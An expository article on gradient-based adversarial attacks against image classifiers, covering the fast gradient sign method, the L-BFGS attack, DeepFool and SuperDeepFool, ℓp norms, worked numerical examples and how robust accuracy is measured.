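# Gradient-based adversarial attacks, from the fast gradient sign method to minimum-norm attacks, and how their strength is compared

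## The problem an attack solves

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a machine-learning model's gradients to find a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. The target is usually an image classifier. The attack adds faint noise to a picture that the model labels correctly, and the model then gives it a different label, although a person still sees the same picture. Researchers have studied such attacks on neural networks since 2013. The attack does not change the trained model, unlike data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from.

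Researchers mostly run these attacks to measure how robust a model is. Croce and Hein (2019) explain in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that exact methods do not scale to large networks, so researchers have to use attacks instead. However, a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust.

### The classifier and its gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x) for K classes, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Most experiments on attacks use one of two datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini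 and Wagner (2016) attacked an ImageNet network with d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203.

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y:

$$L(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

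With those three logits the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

Training lowers this loss by holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights, so it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It needs the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, a list of d numbers that give, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the routine that training already relies on, computes this cheaply, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted when they introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. Written out, with $p_k$ for the probability of class k, the gradient is

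$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x f_y(x) + \sum_k p_k \nabla_x f_k(x)$$

A small step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of all the logits, weighted by the current class probabilities.

### What an attack may change

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the model misclassifies even though the perturbation δ, the change made to the original image x, is small. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, which is harder. An attacker can also run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image, which would take nine runs per image on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a substitute for this procedure that takes less computation but is often less accurate.

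The attacks considered here are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights and can therefore compute gradients. People testing their own models have this access. An outsider who can only submit inputs can still use these attacks by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting adversarial examples against the original model.

Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), so x + δ must stay inside the box [0,1]^d to be a valid image. Stored images also allow only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner found that most earlier work ignored this restriction. They rounded their own results to the nearest level and, when rounding made an attack fail, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

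"Small" needs a measure, and the field uses the ℓp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Substituting p = 1 or p = 2 into the formula gives the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. As p grows, the formula approaches the largest change to any single value, which is the ℓ∞ norm. ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the values that changed. The table gives the size of two very different perturbations under each measure.

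| Norm | What it measures | One value moved from 0 to 1 | All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moved by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 1 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 1 | 0.031 |

An attack with a limit on ℓ0 can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, so the result looks like scattered specks. A limit on ℓ∞ lets the attack change every pixel slightly, which looks like faint grain over the whole picture. ℓ1 also favours sparse changes, while ℓ2 allows many small changes but penalises large ones. None of these norms matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which was best. People usually choose a norm by convention, and a robustness figure can't be interpreted without knowing which norm it refers to.

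### Two optimisation problems

The goal of an attack is to cause a wrong label with a small perturbation, but the smaller the perturbation, the harder it is to change the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that ranks attacks by how close they come to the best known result, sorts them into two families by whether they hold the wrong label or the perturbation size fixed.

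A fixed-budget attack sets a largest allowed size ε, the perturbation budget, and does as much damage as it can within it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

A minimum-norm attack insists on the wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \ne y, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

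The fixed-budget problem suits gradient methods because the loss has a usable gradient, and when a step leaves the allowed region, the attack can move the point back to the nearest allowed one. However, the loss is only a proxy for misclassification. Raising it usually changes the label, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. With ten classes, a model can misclassify one image at a cross-entropy loss just above 0.69 (the true class has a probability slightly under one half, and a single rival slightly over) and correctly classify another at a loss just below 2.30 (all ten classes have nearly equal probability).

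Plain gradient descent fails outright on the minimum-norm problem. The predicted label is constant over whole regions of image space and then jumps at a boundary, so the constraint "the label is wrong" has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and none at all at the jump. Nothing in it indicates which way the boundary lies. The objective is no help either, since it is smallest at δ = 0, the unperturbed image, which is where the search begins. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, follow Carlini and Wagner in replacing the constraint with an inequality on the logits:

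$$f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta) < 0$$

The left-hand side is the margin by which the true class leads. It shrinks gradually as the image approaches the boundary, so it has a useful gradient. The constraint is still highly nonlinear, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes two ways to handle it. Penalty methods add the constraint to the objective with some weight, but they may return an image that the model still classifies correctly. The other approach treats the boundary as flat at each step, solves that easier problem, and repeats.

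A minimum-norm attack takes more work but yields more information. Rony and colleagues observe that solving the minimum-norm problem also solves the fixed-budget problem for every ε. If the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.02, an attack can succeed at any budget of at least 0.02, but not at a smaller one.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier both problems have exact answers, and the answers explain much of how attacks on networks work. Take three inputs and two classes, with a score w·x + b that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.2 and x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). The score is

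1.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.7

so an attack has to bring the score down by 0.7 to reach the boundary, and by a hair more to cross it. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w itself.

Under ℓ∞, every coordinate may move by up to t. The attack lowers the score most by moving each coordinate by t against the sign of its weight, which reduces the score by t(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5t. It therefore needs t = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, and the perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2).

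Under ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it and therefore parallel to w. The length of w is √5.25 ≈ 2.291, so the distance is 0.7/2.291 ≈ 0.306. Each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight, giving a perturbation of about (−0.267, +0.133, −0.067).

The ℓ1 norm measures total movement, so the attack should change only the coordinate where a unit of movement has the most effect. That is the first coordinate, with weight 2, which moves by 0.7/2 = 0.35. This is also the best ℓ0 solution, because it changes only one value. No other coordinate could succeed alone without leaving the box, since the second would have to rise to 1.2 and the third to fall to −1.

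The divisors 3.5, 2.291 and 2 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w. In general, when the box does not get in the way,

$$\text{smallest } \ell_p \text{ perturbation} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the most that a perturbation of size 1 can shift the score. With that definition, the rule is nearly a tautology, since it divides the required shift by the largest shift a perturbation of size 1 can produce. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the rule from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and gives the perturbation that attains equality for each p.

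The same rule also solves the fixed-budget problem. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε shifts a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁. MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 11* derives this bound for beginners. In the example, the score falls to 0.35 at ε = 0.1, which leaves the label unchanged, and to −0.175 at ε = 0.25, which flips it. Because the ℓ1 norm of w is a sum over all the inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that high dimension is enough to make a model vulnerable. For a linear model with as many inputs as the ImageNet network above, changing each value by 1/255, a single step of an 8-bit image, can shift the score by over a thousand times the average size of a weight.

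A neural network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately so. Croce and Hein write the estimated distance from x to the boundary with a rival class l as

$$\frac{|f_l(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\|_q}$$

which is the linear rule with the difference between two logits as the score and its gradient as w. How far to trust the estimate depends on how far the approximation holds. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and block negative ones, are exactly linear within small regions around each image. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the estimate is the true minimum if the nearest boundary is no farther away than the edge of that region. If the edge comes first, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, and the attack has to move, recompute the gradient and try again.

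### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.35 that changes the label, the smallest such perturbation is at most 0.35, but a smaller one may exist. In the linear example under ℓ∞, an attack that moves only the first coordinate would find a valid adversarial example at distance 0.35, although the true minimum is 0.2. A test at ε = 0.3 based on that attack would wrongly count the input as robust.

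One can check whether an attack has found the smallest adversarial perturbation for a linear model, but generally not for a neural network. The exact problem for a network is non-convex and NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Every practical attack is therefore a heuristic, and Croce and Hein found that the attacks of their day sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum perturbation size.

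Lower bounds on robustness need a proof. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) proves that no attack can change the label within a certain ball around an input. Such guarantees tend to be loose. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, leaves them out and relies on attacks, on the grounds that the upper bounds attacks give are typically much tighter. However, these bounds are tight only if the attack is good, and a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can be enough to make a model look more robust than it is.

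Careful testing matters most for models that someone has tried to make robust, usually by adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples generated as it learns.

### From single images to a robustness figure

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Write d(x) for the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that the attack found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model was wrong from the start and d(x) = ∞ if the attack failed. Then, over a test set D,

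$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[d(x) > \varepsilon]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is 1 − ρ(ε). Since d(x) is never below the true minimum, measured robust accuracy is never below the true value for those images, and every error an attack makes favours the model.

Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues call the robustness–perturbation curve in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. For six images with distances 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10, the curve starts at 83%, is at 50% when ε = 0.03, and reaches zero at 0.10. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, since one only has to sort the distances and count how many exceed each ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each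 ε, or a search over budgets for each image, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains.

Many papers report a single number instead. For fixed-budget attacks it is usually the success rate at one conventional budget, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞. For minimum-norm attacks it is often the median perturbation size, the budget at which half the attacks have succeeded, which is 0.03 for the six images. Either number can mislead. If the attack had failed on the last image, the median would still be 0.03, but the curve would flatten at 17%. This would suggest a problem with the attack, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, and the model's label for that square can be correct for at most one class. The choice of budget can also change which model looks more robust. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted curves for eight CIFAR-10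 models and found one that was more robust than a leading adversarially trained model at ε = 0.05 but less robust at ε = 0.15.

Any such figure also depends on how much computation the attack used. The usual unit is the query, which is one forward pass (image in, logits out) or one backward pass (gradient out) through the model for one input. An ordinary gradient step takes two queries. Cinà and colleagues point out that counting iterations is less fair, because some attacks need far more computation per iteration than others. Each iteration of Croce and Hein's attack, for example, takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The fast gradient sign method needs two queries per image. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 settings of one constant when they compared objective functions for their own attack, which comes to about 400,000 queries for a single image and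 target class.

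## 2013–2014: the first attacks on neural networks and the fast gradient sign method

By the end of 2013, two groups had used gradients to attack neural networks. One set a maximum size for the perturbation, and the other searched for the smallest perturbation that would cause a misclassification.

### Lowering a score within a distance limit

Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013 and posted it online in 2017. They worked on computer security, where the classifier is a filter and the attacker wants spam or malware to get past it. The filter gives each sample a score s(x), high for malicious samples and low for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

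$$\min_x \; s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The limit d_max is a perturbation budget. The attacker pushes the score as low as this budget allows instead of stopping as soon as the label flips. Biggio and colleagues argued that a defender could defeat samples that only just flip the label by moving the decision threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli later called this approach maximum-confidence evasion in their survey *Wild Patterns* (2017).

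The algorithm computes the gradient of the score at the current point, scales it to length one, and moves a fixed step against it. If the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, the algorithm projects it back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated their attack by altering an image of a handwritten 3 until a support vector machine (SVM) classified it as a 7, though it barely resembled one. The SVM was a classifier that separated the two digits with a flat boundary. The digits came from MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 grey images of the numerals 0 to 9.

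Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to break it, so the attack could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack initially worked much less often on neural networks because it followed the gradient of their output, which was nearly zero far from the decision boundary. The networks passed their output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and the gradient of a sigmoid output s contains the factor s(1 − s). That factor is 0.25 at the decision boundary and about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% sure. For most malicious files, the descent therefore stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective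 that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files and still provides a useful gradient where the network's output is almost flat. With that term, the attack got past the networks far more often.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier gives the same answer for two nearly identical pictures. They posed this as a minimum-norm problem: for a chosen wrong class t, find the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the model predict t. Since the constraint on the label has no usable gradient, they replaced it with a loss:

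$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss is small when the model is confident in class t, so the second term pulls the image towards t while the first keeps it near the original. The weight c sets the balance between them. If c is close to zero, the perturbation is larger than necessary, and if c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its label. Szegedy and colleagues ran a line search over c, solving the problem again for each value. They wrote that they were looking for the smallest c that works, which looks like a slip, because c multiplies the size of the perturbation and the smallest perturbations therefore come from the largest c at which the model still predicts t.

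For each c, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a solver that keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. It estimates the curvature of the objective from its last few gradients, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The method would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it gives only an approximation, so the perturbation may be larger than necessary.

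The perturbations were still tiny. Szegedy and colleagues reported their size as the root mean square change per pixel value; multiplying this by √d gives the ℓ2 norm. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 levels in a stored image. The network classified all the perturbed examples printed in the paper as "ostrich". On MNIST, the average change needed to bring accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 (an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6) for a small sigmoid network to 0.14 (about 3.9) for a linear classifier trained with a heavy penalty on large weights. The linear classifier also misclassified 20% of clean test images.

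Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well above 0.058, did not fool that sigmoid network on any of the images. Adversarial perturbations could also fool a network they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial examples for one, and scaled the perturbations up to 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of them, against about 3% of images with noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" scattered through image space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals.

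The problem of finding the smallest adversarial perturbation came a year before the fast gradient sign method. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, but running L-BFGS inside a training loop was too slow to be practical, which was one reason to want a faster method.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and Szegedy were both authors of the 2013 paper. A year later, with Shlens, they gave up on finding the smallest perturbation and asked for the most damaging one of a given ℓ∞ size. To avoid a search altogether, they treated the loss as a straight line near the image. With g for the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$,

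$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Under ℓ∞, each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so each term can reach its own maximum. That happens at +ε where gᵢ is positive and at −ε where it is negative, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

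The size of each gᵢ doesn't affect the perturbation because each pixel has its own limit. Changing a pixel that matters little by less than its limit doesn't allow a larger change to one that matters more.

Under ℓ2 all the pixels share one allowance, so it pays to spend it where the gradient is steepest. As with the linear classifier, the best step runs parallel to the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

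Goodfellow and colleagues derived only the ℓ∞ step. Tanay and Griffin used the ℓ2 step in their experiments for *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Both steps follow from the dual-norm rule for linear classifiers.

Suppose the gradient is (0.9, −0.2, 0.05) and ε = 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.115. The ℓ2 step is about (0.098, −0.022, 0.005), with an estimated rise of 0.092. Stretching the ℓ2 step until its first coordinate reaches 0.1 raises the estimate only to about 0.095. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget therefore does better with the sign step, even though it doesn't point in the direction of steepest ascent.

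Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for the fast gradient sign method. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The softmax classifier is a linear model with no hidden layer.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
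| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. Preprocessing had changed the scale of the CIFAR-10 images, so the 0.1 in that row isn't comparable with a budget such as 8/255 on ordinary pixel values.

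The sign step is also an inefficient way to fool a model if the goal is a small total change, though it needs only one gradient. When every pixel moves by 0.25, the root mean square change is 0.25, around four times what L-BFGS needed on the small sigmoid networks, yet the maxout network still classified about a tenth of the digits correctly. This comparison is rough because the networks differ and the sign step does not try to minimise ℓ2 size.

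### Training on one-step examples

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per image, so it is fast enough to use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with an equal mix of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its fast-gradient-sign version, which they recomputed as the weights changed. Error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five runs. Error on fast-gradient-sign examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size instead left that error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

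The 17.9% error rate may understate the network's vulnerability, because the test used the same attack the network had trained against, and a stronger attack could only raise the figure. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network on adversarial examples made for the original network, its error rate was slightly higher, at 19.6%. An attacker who can see the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one who borrows examples from a different model. The gap is less than two percentage points, but it means the single-step attack missed perturbations that existed within the budget. Later researchers found that one-step adversarial training can fail much more badly than this.

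### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack to support a proposed explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They started from the bound for linear models, under which a sign perturbation shifts the score by εmn for n inputs with weights of average magnitude m. The small contributions all shift the score in the same direction, whereas those from random noise mostly cancel. For 784 weights of equal magnitude m, the sign perturbation shifts the score by 784εm, while choosing each sign at random typically shifts it by about 28εm. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' earlier findings with Gaussian noise.

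Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately use nearly linear units because they are easier to train. They took the success of a linear attack as evidence that networks are "too linear". When they moved an image gradually along the sign direction, the class scores changed in almost straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a broad range of directions works, and different networks learn similar weights, a perturbation made for one network has a fair chance of fooling another.

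Tanay and Griffin disputed the argument that high input dimension makes linear classifiers vulnerable. As the number of inputs n grows, the perturbation's effect on the score grows, but so does the score of the unperturbed image, and the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. To misclassify 99% of the digits, the attack needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have about fifty times as many pixels. The experiment shows that increasing the dimension is not enough by itself to make a classifier more vulnerable, but it doesn't rule out an effect on richer data, because enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail.

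They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity is not sufficient to cause them either. The right half of each image is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is random noise in both. The SVM learns to ignore the left half. Moving an image along the SVM's gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, so a person sees the class change as well.

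Tanay and Griffin's own explanation was boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a classifier's boundary tilts steeply along a direction in which images hardly vary, almost every real image can keep its label, but the boundary ends up very close to all of them. To show how this could happen, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, kept a sensible boundary. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every corrupted image and could then be fooled by barely visible, noise-like perturbations similar to those that fool deep networks. They guessed that deep networks overfit in the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea with the conjecture that adversarial training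 removes the tilt.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave evidence against the overfitting part of that guess. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it some other class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% when the new classes were picked at random and 43.7% when each class always became the next one on the list, compared with 10% for guessing. The second result is more convincing because the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label. If the perturbations were only artefacts of overfitting, a network could not learn to recognise real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues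 concluded that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that the success of the fast gradient sign method supports Goodfellow's conjecture about linearity. But they noted that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers had not proved more robust.

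Non-robust features are probably not the whole story. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a network cannot learn anything useful. However, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that were initially sceptical replicated and extended the relabelling result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features stay useful when networks learn in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

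So linearity and high dimension are not enough to cause adversarial examples. But around most images, an ordinarily trained network is close enough to linear for a single gradient to point to a damaging perturbation. The fast gradient sign method needs only this approximate linearity to work, whatever the reason such perturbations exist.

### What one step cannot do

The attacker chooses ε before running the fast gradient sign method, and the method produces a perturbation of exactly that size. If the attack fools a model at ε = 0.25, a perturbation of size 0.05 might have fooled it too. The attacker can reuse the gradient and try smaller values of ε, but this only locates the decision boundary along one direction, and the nearest point on the boundary may lie in a different direction.

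A curved loss causes a worse problem, because a single large step can pass the peak and lower the loss. Suppose that a move of size t along the sign direction changes the loss by t − 5t². The initial slope is 1, so the linear estimate of the rise at ε = 0.25 is 0.25. The loss actually peaks at t = 0.1, where it has risen by 0.05, and at t = 0.25 it is 0.0625 below its starting value. The attack has made the model more confident in the right answer. Robust accuracy measured this way can even rise as ε grows, although true robust accuracy cannot. Taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one lets the attack follow the curve, but requires one gradient computation per step.

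## From 2015: searching for the smallest perturbation with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

By 2015, researchers could easily make a network misclassify an image. They also wanted to measure how far the image was from the decision boundary, but the two existing attacks were poorly suited to this. The L-BFGS attack was slow, and the fast gradient sign method often moved an image much farther than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, divided it by the ℓ2 norm of the image, and defined a classifier's robustness as the average of this ratio over images. Researchers can use this average to compare two networks even when an attack fools both of them on every image.

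In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) approximated their own robustness measures with a linear program. They found that existing defences "overfit" to adversarial examples generated by one algorithm, which is a good reason to measure robustness without relying on a weak attack.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. With two classes and a score f(x) whose sign gives the label, each step is

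$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$$

DeepFool computes each step with the formula for the shortest ℓ2 path to a linear classifier's boundary, using the current gradient in place of the weights. The formula sets the length of each step, so there is no step size to tune. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

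Suppose the score is f(x) = 2 − x₁² − x₂ and DeepFool starts at (0.5, 0), ignoring the limits on pixel values. The score there is 1.75 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so the step is (0.875, 0.875). At the new point, (1.375, 0.875), the score is −0.77, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops with a perturbation of length 1.24. If the score were still positive, DeepFool would compute a new gradient there and step again.

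With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For every class k other than the original class y, compute the gap between the logits, f_k − f_y, and the gradient of that gap, w_k.
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary as |f_k − f_y| / ‖w_k‖₂, and pick the nearest class.
3. Move the image by |f_k − f_y| / ‖w_k‖₂² times w_k for that class.
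4. If the label is still y, return to the first step from the new point. The nearest class may now be a different one.
5. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

DeepFool needs the last step because its iterations often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. For other norms, it uses the dual norm in the distance estimate and changes each iteration's step to match. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually fooled a network in fewer than three iterations.

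They compared it with both earlier attacks. In the table, size means the average ℓ2 perturbation divided by the norm of the image, and time is for one image. They ran the two ImageNet networks on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

| Network | DeepFool: size, time | Fast gradient sign: size, time | L-BFGS: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
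| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | – |

DeepFool was more than 30 times faster than L-BFGS and found slightly smaller perturbations. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave that method a single ε for each network, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. They also measured the perturbations in ℓ2, although the fast gradient sign method is designed for ℓ∞. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations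 were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

They also showed that testing a defence with a crude attack can give misleading results. They trained the Network in Network model further on fast-gradient-sign examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Measurements with DeepFool showed that robustness dropped after the first pass, but those with the fast gradient sign method missed the drop and exaggerated the later improvement. Further training on DeepFool examples raised measured robustness by about 40% on this network and 50% on the MNIST networks, but these gains were also measured with DeepFool, so a better attack might find smaller ones.

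### Why DeepFool's perturbations are too large

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the search is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. In the two-dimensional example, the perturbation has length 1.24, but the straight line from the start to the final point crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.93, so DeepFool went too far. It also went in the wrong direction, because the nearest point on the boundary is 0.858 away.

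In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) looked for both errors on real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could shrink most of DeepFool's perturbations to about 90% of their original length before they stopped working. To check direction, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. This should be close to 1, because the shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle. For DeepFool it was 0.89 on a small LeNet but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18, a much deeper network.

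SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with one extra operation. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes. At that point it computes w, the gradient of the gap between the new class's logit and the original class's, which is approximately perpendicular to the nearby boundary. It then projects the whole perturbation, measured from the original image x, onto w:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

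where x̃ is the point that DeepFool reached. The projection can only shorten the perturbation. If the image regains its original label, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from the new point and projects again. At the end, a line search moves the result back towards the original image until it is close to the boundary.

In the example, w points along (2.75, 1), and the projection turns (0.875, 0.875) into (1.05, 0.38). This point is still misclassified. The line search then finds the boundary at a distance of 0.858, which matches the true minimum to three decimal places.

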